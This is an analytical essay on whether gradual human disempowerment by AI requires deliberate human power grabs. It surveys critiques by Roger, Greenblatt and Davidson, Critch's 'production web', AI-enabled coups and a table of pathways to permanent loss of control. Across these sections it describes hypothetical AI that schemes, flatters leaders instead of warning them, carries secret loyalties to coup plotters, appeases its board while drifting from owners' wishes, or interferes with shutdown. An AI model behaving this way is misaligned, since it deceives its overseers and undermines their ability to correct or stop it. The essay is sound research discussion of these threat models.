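# Does gradual AI disempowerment depend on people seizing or misusing power?

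## The gradual disempowerment argument and the objection to it

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud set out the idea in January 2025, and a version appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that incremental improvements in AI could weaken people's influence over the institutions they depend on until people could no longer recover it. In their account, this happens without AI systems abruptly seizing control, the scenario in most earlier writing about AI catastrophe. They count the outcome as an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss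 of humanity's potential.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, groups the paper with three others from 2025. All four assume that AI improves without interruption while people gradually lose influence.

Critics have objected that these stories implicitly depend on some people choosing to sideline others. If so, the real danger is the misuse of AI or the concentration of power in a few hands, and it is misleading to describe disempowerment as a process for which no one is to blame.

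### The argument in steps

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Institutions serve people largely because they need them. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers; a company needs workers and customers. The tendency of institutions to serve people for this reason is implicit alignment. It works alongside explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice.
2. AI removes the need. When machines do the work and the fighting, an institution can neglect people at little cost to itself, as states that live on oil revenue arguably already can.
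3. Organisations that refuse to replace people lose ground to organisations that do replace them.
4. Losses in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. Economic power shapes political decisions and the stories a society tells about itself, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend.
5. After enough of this, people can no longer reverse the process.

Much of the argument depends on its first step, which Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who once led a team at the AI company Anthropic, defended in an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He said Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He attributes democracy less to moral enlightenment than to competition, since countries that schooled ordinary people and let them share in government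 grew richer and fought better than countries that did not. His account implies that the same competition could reward governments for taking that power away.

Duvenaud expects investors to stop funding human skills, including through universities, once automated alternatives bring a higher return. One reply is comparative advantage, the principle that a less productive worker is still worth hiring for some tasks because the more productive one cannot do everything at once. Duvenaud accepts that, on this reasoning, people may always have some job. But dealing with a person has its own costs, and a slow, unreliable human starts to look like a hazard in fast production built around machines.

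Duvenaud's example for the state is protest. A government today can put up with blocked roads because most people have jobs to go back to, and it must let people move about freely because it needs them at work. If 30% or 40% of people had no work and could spend all day agitating with AI's help, Duvenaud thinks a government that tolerated this would face collapse, and governments that restricted civil liberties would have the advantage. Any party that won office would come under the same pressure.

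Cultures have so far had to keep their members productive, and therefore alive, which has limited which ideas survive. That limit disappears when AI does the producing, so a creed hostile to human life would no longer ruin the society that adopted it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a largely critical set of notes on the paper, praises it on this point, but adds that as long as people have money, they decide which books, films and ideas find buyers.

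Duvenaud describes a late stage in which the domains reinforce one another. The machine economy has doubled many times, and land or energy has become scarce. A family lives comfortably on one acre that could support millions of virtual beings, and the surrounding culture comes to see the family as selfish, even "criminally decadent". The family produces nothing and decides nothing, so its property rights may no longer protect it. Duvenaud calls this one of the fuzzier parts of his story and concedes that people might keep collecting a small rent forever. This is a large concession because critics focus on what happens to the owners.

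A separate objection is that these stories work only if AI is misaligned. To isolate the question about people, the discussion below mostly assumes intent-aligned AI, meaning AI that does what the person or body directing it wants.

### What it means to lose power

"Disempowerment" can refer to quite different losses. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes power over others from power to achieve things. Power over others is the extent to which someone can get them to do what they would not otherwise do. Power to achieve things is the capacity to take a broad range of actions.

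Power over people does not always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who sets the training and assigns the positions with the team's consent and for its good. He calls illegitimate power over people domination, which always has a victim because it requires someone to be dominated. Power to achieve things, by contrast, can grow without disempowering anyone. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and the patients can do more too. But Bales adds that an agent may build up this kind of power by taking resources from a limited stock, in which case others lose power.

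By the same reasoning, people can lose the power to achieve things without anyone else gaining it. When a fishing ground collapses, every fleet loses the ability to fish there and none gains it. Domination requires a dominator, so it is fair to ask who took the power when people are dominated. But if humanity loses the ability to steer its own future, there may be no one who took it.

Bales writes about AI takeover and sets aside the gradual route, but two more of his terms apply to it. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a good life. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. One can happen without the other. Duvenaud imagines a long period in which people enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them, and those people would be disenfranchised well before they were incapacitated.

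Bales sets a demanding standard for full disenfranchisement, under which even rule by "the dictatorial whims of a single human" would not count. This standard distinguishes two outcomes that critics and defenders of the argument often confuse. In total disempowerment, no human, however rich or highly placed, keeps meaningful influence over the future. In power concentration, a few humans keep or gain control and most people lose it. Someone with neither money nor office might find the two hard to tell apart, but they need different explanations. Power concentration leaves somebody at the top who may be able to stop the process, while total disempowerment requires that even those people lose control.

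In the discussion under *Gradual Disempowerment*, the post that presented the paper on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter raised this point by asking for a plausible story that ends with AI systems pursuing values no human endorses, rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians in charge. Another put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment or extreme power concentration at about 40%, but that estimate covers both outcomes, so it doesn't help settle which one the argument supports.

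### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that analysts usually sorted the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from an AI system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads a situation and crashes. Misuse here means a person using AI to do harm that they intend or knowingly accept.

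Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this pair left something out. Their example is the view, which historians still dispute, that Europe's railways helped cause the First World War. On this view, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them, but they changed what it was prudent for each government to do. A structural cause lies in the incentives and rules people act under, not in any one person's aim.

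They also offer a test for whether a cause is structural. In cases of accident or misuse, an engineer or a criminal could have made the harm much less likely by acting differently. When the cause is structural, the risk stays about the same even if one agent acts differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

Gradual disempowerment looks structural by this test, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed the displacement of labour among the structural effects of AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single agent causing a single defining event. But this classification reflects how proponents describe the scenario, so it will not persuade an objector who thinks they have overlooked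 the human choices in it.

A structural cause doesn't exclude the other kinds of cause either. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a person whom its sensors had detected in time for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to show that an apparent accident can have structural causes. The case also shows that structural pressure works through people's decisions.

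Whether a cause is structural is a separate question from whether anyone deserves blame, but the word "structural" can obscure this. In the comments under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that the word suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people readily call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

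### Three claims in one objection

At the deliberate end of the range is the power grab: a deliberate and illegitimate attempt by a person or small group to take control. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how one might work. A coup has always required supporters, and leaders who could replace their soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to them would no longer have to win any. Nobody doubts that this would be a human act. The objection to gradual disempowerment is harder to assess because it combines three claims:

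- (A) Some humans would keep power, so the outcome is power concentration and not total disempowerment.
- (B) The process runs only because someone chooses to sideline others.
- (C) Whoever makes the choices that drive the process is culpable, that is, deserves blame for the outcome, whether for intending it, foreseeing it or carelessly ignoring it.

Much of claim B depends on the word "only". Duvenaud's own story includes a government that restricts its citizens on purpose, so he can hardly deny that people sometimes choose to sideline others. But he denies that a different government would have acted otherwise for long. B is therefore interesting only in a stronger form, which says that the process would have stopped if those people had chosen differently. This is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test again. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the paper's authors doubted that the line is sharp. He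 suggested that the slower the change, the harder it becomes to tell a selfish power grab from growth driven by fear of being outcompeted, and he asked whether founding a company or a political party counts as a power grab. By the definition above it normally does not, though a company that uses AI labour to outgrow all its rivals could still leave a great many people without influence.

Each of the three claims can be true while the other two are false.

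In A, thousands of companies adopt AI one after another because it is cheaper. Wages shrink, and the income goes to shareholders, who keep real influence over what happens next. Power has concentrated without a culprit, since no owner set out to exclude anyone, and none could reasonably have foreseen the combined result or prevented it alone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts a route of this kind, in which elites let markets, competition and cultural change run their course and everyone else loses power. So even people who expect power to concentrate disagree about intent. *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing an overview of the subject, reports that some of them mostly fear deliberate seizure, while others fear economic forces that empower a few people who never aimed for it. *Extreme power concentration* starts from nearly the same premises as Kulveit and colleagues,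 that AI obeys its operators and that people lose leverage when nobody needs their work, and arrives at an outcome in which a few people hold power.

For B, imagine a pandemic in which the world's governments suspend their parliaments and hand their ministries to AI because they have good reason to believe that millions will otherwise die. Without that decision, people would have kept their say in government. Years later nobody, including the officials, can change what the systems do, so disempowerment is total. If the officials had no better option and could not have known that the handover would last, they may well deserve no blame.

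C can also stand alone, as in a case where executives and ministers automate their organisations to cut costs, with no wish to exclude anyone. Anyone who refused would soon have been replaced by someone less scrupulous. But they received warnings and never asked what would happen if everybody did the same, and they eventually lose control along with everyone else. Nobody kept power or chose to sideline others, but it is reasonable to blame them for carelessness on that scale. Their carelessness isn't misuse, because they neither intended the harm nor knowingly accepted it. A commenter under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* placed negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse, and read the post as allowing that most of the existential risk from AI might lie there.

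## The case that human choices and power grabs do the work

The critics who have engaged most closely with gradual disempowerment accept much of it. AI safety researchers Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and Tom Davidson agree that most people could lose their bargaining power once nobody needs their work. But they disagree with Kulveit and his co-authors about the final step, in which the people at the top lose power too.

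1. AI is intent-aligned, so the people directing it can get an honest answer from it when they want one.
2. When automation begins, some people already own the companies and run the governments, so they are the ones directing the AI.
3. These people want to keep their power, and they will ask what a proposed change would do to it.
4. No pressure on them is strong enough to make them give it up knowingly.
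5. Some humans therefore keep power. If everyone else loses it, the result is power concentration. Total disempowerment would need a further cause, most obviously AI that turns out to be misaligned.

None of these steps involves anyone acting maliciously. But Davidson and two colleagues have also described a deliberate route to power concentration, the AI-enabled coup, which Davidson finds more plausible than a gradual process that leaves everyone powerless.

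### What would have to fail

In a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, Roger said the paper was probably right about implicit alignment, but he expected its dynamics to end in "a scary power concentration". He thought total disempowerment unlikely because of three properties of today's world that he expected to last.

- **Baseline alignment.** AI systems are aligned well enough that their makers can prevent gross lying and tampering with measurements if they want to. Some cheating will occur, as it does in companies, but Roger expects laws against it and AI "police" to enforce them.
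- **No strong AI rights before full alignment.** No powerful society gives highly productive AI systems human-like rights, above all property rights, until people are fairly confident that those systems share human values. A business run entirely by AI might get the legal status of a company, but humans would own its surplus.
- **No hot global war.** Nobody faces a situation in which a conflict with a decent chance of destroying humanity looks like a good idea.

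Roger argues that while these conditions hold, owners know what their AI is doing and can redirect it, politicians can change a system whose results are obviously bad, and audiences can choose what they watch and read.

He isn't very confident about baseline alignment. He puts the chance that AI able to replace people would scheme, meaning secretly work towards its own goals, at perhaps 20%. He gives perhaps another 10% to systems that lie or tamper without scheming, despite some effort to prevent it. He also concedes that ruling out a global war may assume the conclusion. And he accepts that if the world lost one of the three properties, the paper's feedback loops would make that property hard to recover. But he disagrees about how the slide begins, and he asked the paper's authors to start from a world like the present one and say which property would fail first.

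One of them answered that it would be AI rights. He agreed that the law would probably not grant these rights, but he expected competition to push organisations into letting AI make the decisions in practice. He did not think his case depended on war or outright lying, since much of the harm from unethical business comes from ruthless optimisation that involves no false statements. The dispute then became whether owning the machines would let people decide anything, rather than whether people would own them. Roger was not persuaded, arguing that shareholders today know little about how their companies operate, yet the companies still mostly work for them, and that shareholders could probably fill the world with happy lizards if they wanted to.

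### The demand for a concrete story

Roger, a commenter, asked for a plausible story of total disempowerment. He suggested "a simple caricature scenario" in which he could believe each step, ending with AI systems settling the stars while the remaining humans slowly starve. He wanted an existence proof, a single example showing that such an outcome is possible. An essay on defending the world against out-of-control AI had once persuaded him of a different danger by telling a specific story.

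A story in which everyone loses power is hard to write because shareholders, dictators and corrupt politicians all have to lose, and usually one group's loss is another's gain. Roger could imagine an aggressively anti-capitalist state ruining the shareholders, but then that state's officials would hold the power. He also tried a stranger version, in which algorithms built to hold people's attention turn the public against shareholders, and the government spends the wealth on huge AI projects that produce only more AI, instead of sharing it out. For this to end in total disempowerment, no shareholder, taxpayer or corrupt politician can get rich from it. There must also be a reason why no candidate wins an election by pointing out that people are starving while the government funds these projects. Even if the media had persuaded a tenth of the population to prefer the projects to food, the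 other nine-tenths would presumably notice.

Roger described his own position as very far from airtight, and the lack of a good story is only modest evidence against a slow process with many causes, since people can be right about a trend without being able to describe how it will unfold. But describing institutional incentives doesn't establish the disputed claim that *everyone* loses, because the same incentives affect a voter and a president differently.

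*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a chain of events that requires "no malice". In this account, selective outrage makes human deliberation look inefficient, so governments delegate more to AI. People then lose the capacity to govern and eventually can no longer contest AI decisions. This is believable for ordinary citizens, who could lose their influence while still having a vote, but less so for a head of government who can ask an honest AI adviser where the delegation is leading and then cancel it. To show that the chain leads to total disempowerment, a defender would have to explain why that person doesn't ask, or asks and cannot act.

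The same standard applies to people who fear power concentration. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), concentration alone does not show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Anyone who predicts either outcome from concentration has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. Roger's shareholders might use their power badly, use it well, or lose some of it at the next election.

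### Self-interest as a safeguard

Greenblatt explained why the powerful would act in time. He first objected to the paper without having read it in detail. One of its authors later defended him, conceding that he had raised an obvious objection that the paper did not directly address.

Greenblatt's argument assumes that people can make AI serve the individual it works for without much extra effort or expense. Suppose a company's board is considering letting AI run the business. The directors can ask an AI what each possible arrangement would lead to, and reject any in which it predicts that they and the shareholders would permanently lose control. They can still let AI make every business decision, because Greenblatt is concerned with who ultimately gets to spend the profits. He concedes that there would be trouble if every AI in an organisation served the organisation's official mission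 and not any person. But he thinks people who hold power are too savvy to put such an AI in charge.

This argument doesn't require rivals to reach any agreement. Each shareholder or minister looks after their own position, and Greenblatt expects that to be enough for some of them to keep their positions. He relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that whatever plan a power-seeking AI could follow to gain influence, an equally capable AI could follow for a human client. Humans with such AI should therefore keep roughly their initial share of influence, provided that they save their wealth rather than consume it.

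Greenblatt acknowledges that the argument could fail if everyone's pursuit of power did so much damage to everyone else that all humans ended up with almost nothing. He sees no plausible case that this would happen if alignment were solved, and he thinks the paper doesn't provide one. His confidence depends partly on how destructive competition would become and whether rivals could restrain it.

Another participant in the discussion doubted that powerful people would take good advice, and gave the example of Hugo Chávez. As president of Venezuela, Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have told him that price controls would hurt his country, but he imposed them anyway. This is a weaker objection to Greenblatt's argument than it seems, because the argument only requires rulers to listen to advice about keeping their own power, which most rulers care about. Chávez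 disregarded advice about Venezuela's interests, and he remained president until his death.

He is not an optimist about AI in general. He considers all of these outcomes at least somewhat plausible if people fail to cooperate:

- misaligned AI seeks power for itself;
- people use AI to grab power;
- bioweapons or other weapons of mass destruction spread until somebody uses them;
- industry grows so explosively that it literally boils the oceans.

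Greenblatt also finds it "pretty plausible" that conflict during the transition would kill more than half of humanity, even without misaligned AI. People might go crazy under AI's persuasion, or waste the resources of space because they didn't think carefully. But of the four listed disasters, he thinks only power-seeking by misaligned AI is a very plausible route to total disempowerment. Even a terrible bioweapon would probably leave survivors, and some of them would be in charge. A successful human power grab leaves a human in charge by definition, provided the AI stays loyal. Greenblatt imagines the plotters making AI systems loyal to themselves, misleading the public about what is going on and keeping other people away from honest AI advisers, so the people they deceive would lose power to them rather than to AI.

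### Davidson's test

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, Davidson tests these doubts by looking for a scenario that meets three conditions. It must not depend crucially on misaligned AI, it must disempower all humans rather than just concentrate power, and it must be about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or an AI-enabled coup. He had not heard of one that met all three. He therefore treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way of looking at misalignment and power concentration, but doubts that it is an important risk of its own.

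A scenario can be coherent and still fail this test because the dangers it must match are so plausible. Davidson thinks there are coherent scenarios in which everyone loses power even though people have solved alignment, but he guesses that they are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He gives no absolute probability. If those disasters had a 20% chance, the scenarios would have a 2% chance, which is still a large chance of permanently losing control of the future. Davidson's ratio is a reason to work on coups and misalignment first, but it doesn't show that total disempowerment depends on them.

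Davidson makes Roger's demand more specific by asking how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading AI companies would come to lose power. A few countries and companies dominate AI, and he counts only dozens of people in control of them. He thinks they could get truthful AI and would want it, and that it would warn them of what was coming. He expects such a small group to be able to coordinate. Even if they couldn't, he suggests, they could wait in a bunker or have their brains scanned while their AI delegates fought, then take control of the resources afterwards. He wants the paper's defenders to weigh how strong the pressure to "compete viciously" really is against these people's reasons not to lose everything, which the paper's abstraction makes hard.

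Davidson then tried to write the missing story himself. In his version, AI companies know how to make truthful AI but don't offer it, because customers prefer flattery and honest systems make the companies look bad. The companies won't admit this even internally, so their owners and staff get no honest advice either. Governments want AI that flatters their motives and justifies their rivalry with other states. No adviser warns of the approaching catastrophe. A minority may still use honest AI, but others take this group's arguments as attacks, and the group controls less than 1% of the world's wealth.

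In this story, leaders lack the honest adviser that Greenblatt's argument relies on, even though the AI isn't disobedient. An AI that tells a president what he wants to hear is, in one sense, doing what he wants. Intent alignment therefore doesn't guarantee that powerful people will learn the truth in time.

Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that honesty might well carry over to questions they can't check. Employees would have strong reasons to want honest systems, and companies could always use them internally. Disempowerment in the story is also not quite total, because the minority with honest AI could keep its small share of the wealth. To make it total, Davidson supposes that a vote might decide how the stars are used and that the minority would lose the vote. Davidson,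 though a critic, has thus partly met Roger's demand.

Another reason Davidson worries more about power grabs is that a coup might not become apparent until it was too late to resist. A gradual loss of control would give people years to understand it and respond, with powerful AI to help them.

### Coups that need few accomplices

Davidson set out this rival danger with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, which starts from the point that every coup has needed supporters. Soldiers could refuse orders, as *Extreme power concentration* points out, and officials could work slowly. A plotter has to get enough of these people to cooperate, and each of them has to guess what the others will do. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), an analysis of how civilian control over AI-dependent armed forces could fail, takes a related point from research on coups,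 that visible signs of control and expected support influence whether military units comply. The need for cooperation therefore gives many people some power to stop a coup, including those who aren't trying to defend democracy and only want to avoid joining the losing side.

Loyal AI would remove this check, because it would not hesitate for fear that the coup might fail. *Extreme power concentration* credits democracies with defences such as professional norms and vetoes spread among many offices. These defences all depend on a would-be ruler needing many humans to cooperate.

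A very small group could also control that AI. *AI-enabled power grabs*, a short profile from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, draws largely on the coup report. It points out that people could copy an AI system indefinitely, so one person with enough computing power might direct the equivalent of an army. It says this might be tried by insiders at an AI company, military leaders, or politicians who use AI to entrench themselves. It also warns of secret loyalties, in which a system that appears to serve the public really serves one person or a small group.

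Greenblatt argues that intent alignment protects the powerful, but on the power-grab view it also makes them more dangerous, because plotters need AI that does what they want. *Extreme power concentration* quotes Davidson's comparison between an AI takeover and a coup. In both, superhuman AI seizes power, but in a takeover it is misaligned and acts for itself, while in a coup it acts for a small group that controls it. Solving alignment would make a takeover less likely, but a coup would still be possible unless developers also built AI that obeyed the law when its operator didn't.

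A ruler who replaced his generals with AI might still depend on other people. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* notes that AI can increase a state's capacity while making its leader dependent on AI agents and the firms that provide them. A coup might then require a handful of accomplices at those firms rather than thousands of soldiers.

AI is another danger to the plotter. In a forum discussion of the coup report, a commenter argued that a person attempting such a coup would have to trust AI with the seizure of power and could not easily use humans to keep it in check. Misaligned AI might then keep the power for itself. Total disempowerment could therefore begin with a deliberate human act, in which case B would be true and A false.

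Power grabs and slow economic change can also happen together. In interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of her view, Hadshar expects extreme concentration of power to involve some of both, along with damage to people's ability to make sense of events.

The coup account is limited as an argument against gradual disempowerment because it describes a different danger. Even if a coup is much more likely than a gradual loss of control, it doesn't follow that the gradual process depends on plotters. A deliberate act also doesn't always establish the strong form of B, since a different choice might not have stopped the process. One person's restraint prevents a coup if nobody else is in a position to seize power, but it changes much less if twenty people are. In that case, the structural cause is whatever put twenty people in that position.

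### Which claims these authors defend

A is the common ground. The coup report supports B and C, but only for coups.

| | A: some humans keep power | B: the process runs only because someone chooses to sideline others | C: the people whose choices drive it deserve blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roger | Defends it while his three properties hold | Does not defend it; he expects the paper's own dynamics to concentrate power | Does not argue it |
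| Greenblatt | Defends it if alignment is cheap | Does not defend it; he treats power grabs as one danger among several | Does not argue it |
| Davidson, in his notes | Defends it as much the likelier outcome | Rejects it; he accepts that power can concentrate without a plot | Does not argue it |
| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | Expect it if a coup succeeds and the AI stays loyal | Support it for coups only | Imply it for coups only |

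Greenblatt comes closer to C than the table suggests. He thinks people at the top would see a threat to their own power coming and choose to avoid it, and that they could keep everyone else alive without becoming much less competitive. If he is right on both points, they could also foresee what automation would do to everyone else and soften it without falling far behind. Greenblatt does not discuss blame, but on his view the powerful could not easily claim they had no choice.

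## The case that no one needs to intend it

Roger and Greenblatt expect people at the top to protect their own position. Defenders of the structural view can accept this. They argue that each of these people controls only one organisation, while the outcome depends on how all the organisations compete.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch worked out this position in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. An agent-agnostic process continues no matter which people or machines carry out its parts. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and different people may take the lead along the way. If someone wanted to keep one member from getting there, it might be easier to persuade the whole group not to go.

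### The production web

In Critch's main story, technology firms sell a "management assistant" that analyzes a company's cash flows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly, and before long it replaces some chief executives. Companies that hold back from automating fall behind. The most automated ones, in industries such as construction and utilities, trade with one another so quickly that they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years software and robots do almost all the work, and the former staff have left with generous retirement packages.

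At first people do very well, because goods are plentiful and cheap. But banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies, and government auditors lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts can't help, because they judge competition cases by harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, the factories are well defended and supply too many basic needs for anyone to stop them. The companies go on using up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen until people can't survive.

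In Critch's second version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In a third, the banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or decline. Some people call for a shutdown, but governments could achieve it only through a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

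Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat does. If one company slows down to consult people, its rivals take its customers. Replacing its chief executive with a more scrupulous one therefore changes little except who does the automating.

He argues similarly that having people carry out a military policy doesn't help when the policy itself is the danger. In his example, two countries use AI to watch each other's arsenals, and each promises to answer an attack with annihilation. After a false alarm, the machines retaliate automatically in one version, and in another, human officers retaliate because those are their orders.

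Critch thinks it is equally correct to say that many agents together destroyed humanity and to say that competitive pressure did, just as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. He wants to give every agent a strong preference for human survival, as the first description suggests, and to reduce competitive pressure, as the second suggests.

The three versions isolate the story's underlying assumption, that companies lose if they slow down and that nobody can stop them all. But one author wrote all three, so their shared ending is not evidence that a real economy would behave this way.

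### Would the machines warn their owners?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, questioned the story at length in the discussion below it. He asked how the shareholders would lose out. A company AI that served its owners would automate and invest as fast as any rival, because that makes money. But producing quickly doesn't determine who receives the proceeds, and Christiano couldn't identify the decision at which such an AI would stop paying its owners. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading.

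Christiano thought competition would work too slowly in any case. Suppose people save 99% of their income on average and one person saves only 95%. He estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If everyone earns the same return, compounding gives a fall closer to a third, which strengthens his point. He thought keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a small part of such wealth.

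Critch replied that the meetings with the board would be dropped first. Early on, the AI chief executive checks in regularly, which keeps its decisions close to what the directors want. But the check-ins slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to act without them. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would slow down, but they never reach an agreement, and competition law may prevent one. The directors disregard an honest warning because of the oversight cost, which is the speed or profit an organisation loses by keeping humans in charge of its AI.

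Christiano would not call that AI aligned. For him, a standard example of misalignment is a system that keeps its directors happy day to day while drifting away from what they really want. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree. He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 multiplied the same way is practically zero. The arithmetic applies to a company only if small errors compound and nobody corrects them, and the two men disagree about whether anyone would.

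Another participant suggested that the dispute depended on how much work a check-in takes. If one team can correct the AI in a couple of days, it has drifted only slightly, and the problem is a market in which even two days is too long. If correcting it takes a large part of the effort of training it, Christiano's description fits better.

The person who cited Chávez against Greenblatt in 2025 also found a gap in Christiano's reasoning. Christiano infers from a terrible outcome that the AI wasn't serving its owner. But people want incompatible things. A director might want both to beat a rival this year and to be alive in thirty years, and an AI could faithfully serve the first wish even if that undermines the second. Critch's story could therefore happen even if AIs obey their owners. It is still hard to believe that this would happen with every director, since most people care a great deal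 about staying alive and would say so as the danger came closer.

When Christiano asked why ruthless organisations would win, Critch described two cultures that both want to preserve human values. One of them develops a subculture that cares mainly about efficiency and power, and whose AI does what the subculture wants. The subculture makes its host culture more productive, too gradually to alarm anyone, until the other culture has to tolerate a similar subculture to keep up. Eventually even the people in these subcultures lose control. This version no longer requires misaligned AI, but it does require people who value power above human survival, so it is a weaker example of a process in which no one is to blame. Christiano still didn't see why such people would outgrow others who cared about human flourishing and invested just as much. After several more exchanges, Critch proposed to address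 the confusion in a separate post.

Another participant in the discussion expected governments to intervene. He argued, much as Davidson later did, that only a few leaders would have to agree and that honest AI would warn them. He thought these leaders would act as they have in avoiding nuclear war, not as they have on climate change. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10% chance that, within this century, two or more cultures would gradually loosen their control over technology until humanity died out. He gave about a 3% chance to a takeover by a single power.

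### Selection in place of intention

Critch's reasoning is a reply to B, the claim that the process runs only because someone chooses to sideline others. In an industry of a hundred companies, some directors might delegate to AI out of greed, some on a consultant's advice, and some to cut prices for poor customers, while others refuse on principle. If delegation makes a company grow faster, the companies that delegated most will hold most of the market after some years. No director's character or motives need to change for this to happen, because the companies that refused will have closed or sold out to their rivals. The industry may still look as if it attracts people who like handing power to machines.

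In its strong form, B is the claim that the process would have stopped if those people had chosen differently. Whether that is true depends on how many of them choose differently. If one director changes her mind, her competitors take her customers and the industry ends up in the same place. If all hundred agree to stop, or a government makes them, the process does stop. Critch accepts this, since the remedy he hopes for is a bargain among the boards. The selection argument therefore refutes B as a claim about particular individuals, but not as a claim about all of them together. Whether the whole group deserves blame for failing to agree is a separate question.

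Selection also has to be strong enough. Companies must differ in how much they delegate, the advantage from delegating must be large and lasting enough to decide which survive, and outside bodies must not overrule the result. Even then, the market may reward companies only for delegating business decisions. Greenblatt's directors could delegate all of those and keep the right to spend the profits without slowing down. Competition would have to remove that right too for disempowerment to be total.

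A milder form of selection could start sooner. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, human workers will probably face competition from teams of humans and AI before they face it from autonomous AI. Relying on an assistant can distort a person's picture of reality or lead them to make value judgements that aren't really their own. If such teams still outperform people working alone, a growing share of important work will express values that people don't hold. Nobody on these teams needs to want this, but the argument holds only if the distortion is common and doesn't hurt performance.

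The philosopher Petr Jedlička raises a sociological objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* He points out that all the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario strengthens the process. In real societies, people notice what is happening and organise against it. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people may still decline to walk through. The objection is weak for a single company, because a rival will walk through instead, but it is serious for a whole country, because competition between companies does not eliminate laws that bind all of them. Critch's third version includes a protest movement, but it comes too late to succeed.

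### Eight routes to permanent loss

Even a strong process can be reversible, and if people can switch their AI systems off, it is not obvious why they couldn't take back control whenever they liked. A draft posted on LessWrong in 2025 by a researcher mentored by Duvenaud, Douglas, Krueger and Kulveit describes eight pathways by which disempowerment could still become permanent. It assumes that developers know how to build powerful AI that shuts down when asked and doesn't try to prevent shutdown, though it doesn't require every system to be built that way. It also allows that people may have superhuman advisers that don't scheme.

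| Pathway | How control disappears for good | Does it need a power-seeker? |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | Only a dictator, or the boards of automated companies, can still switch anything off | A human, in the version with a coup |
| Voluntary handover | People disable the off switch because they think AI has moral standing, see it as a worthy successor, or fear that others will misuse the switch | Neither |
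| Misaligned AI | Competition produces systems that existing methods cannot align, or favours systems that happen to interfere with shutdown | An AI |
| Legal lock-in | The law gives AI a right not to be shut down, or rights to own property and vote | Neither |
| Cultural drift | AI produces most of the culture, which comes to favour human disempowerment | Neither |
| Costly shutdown | People depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would be a catastrophe | Neither |
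| Uncompetitive veto | Organisations that ever overrule their AI lose to those that never do | Neither |
| Failed coordination | Everyone would gain from acting together, but each gains more by letting the others go first | Neither |

Six of the eight need neither a power-seeking human nor a power-seeking AI, but that count overstates the support for the structural view. Legal lock-in may not be enough on its own, since a legislature can repeal a law unless AI has gained political representation or the constitution forbids the change. Failed coordination matters only when acting alone puts an actor at a disadvantage, so it and the uncompetitive veto are really two parts of the same problem. A voluntary handover doesn't require anyone to want power, but someone must decide to disable the switch, and an objector can point to that decision.

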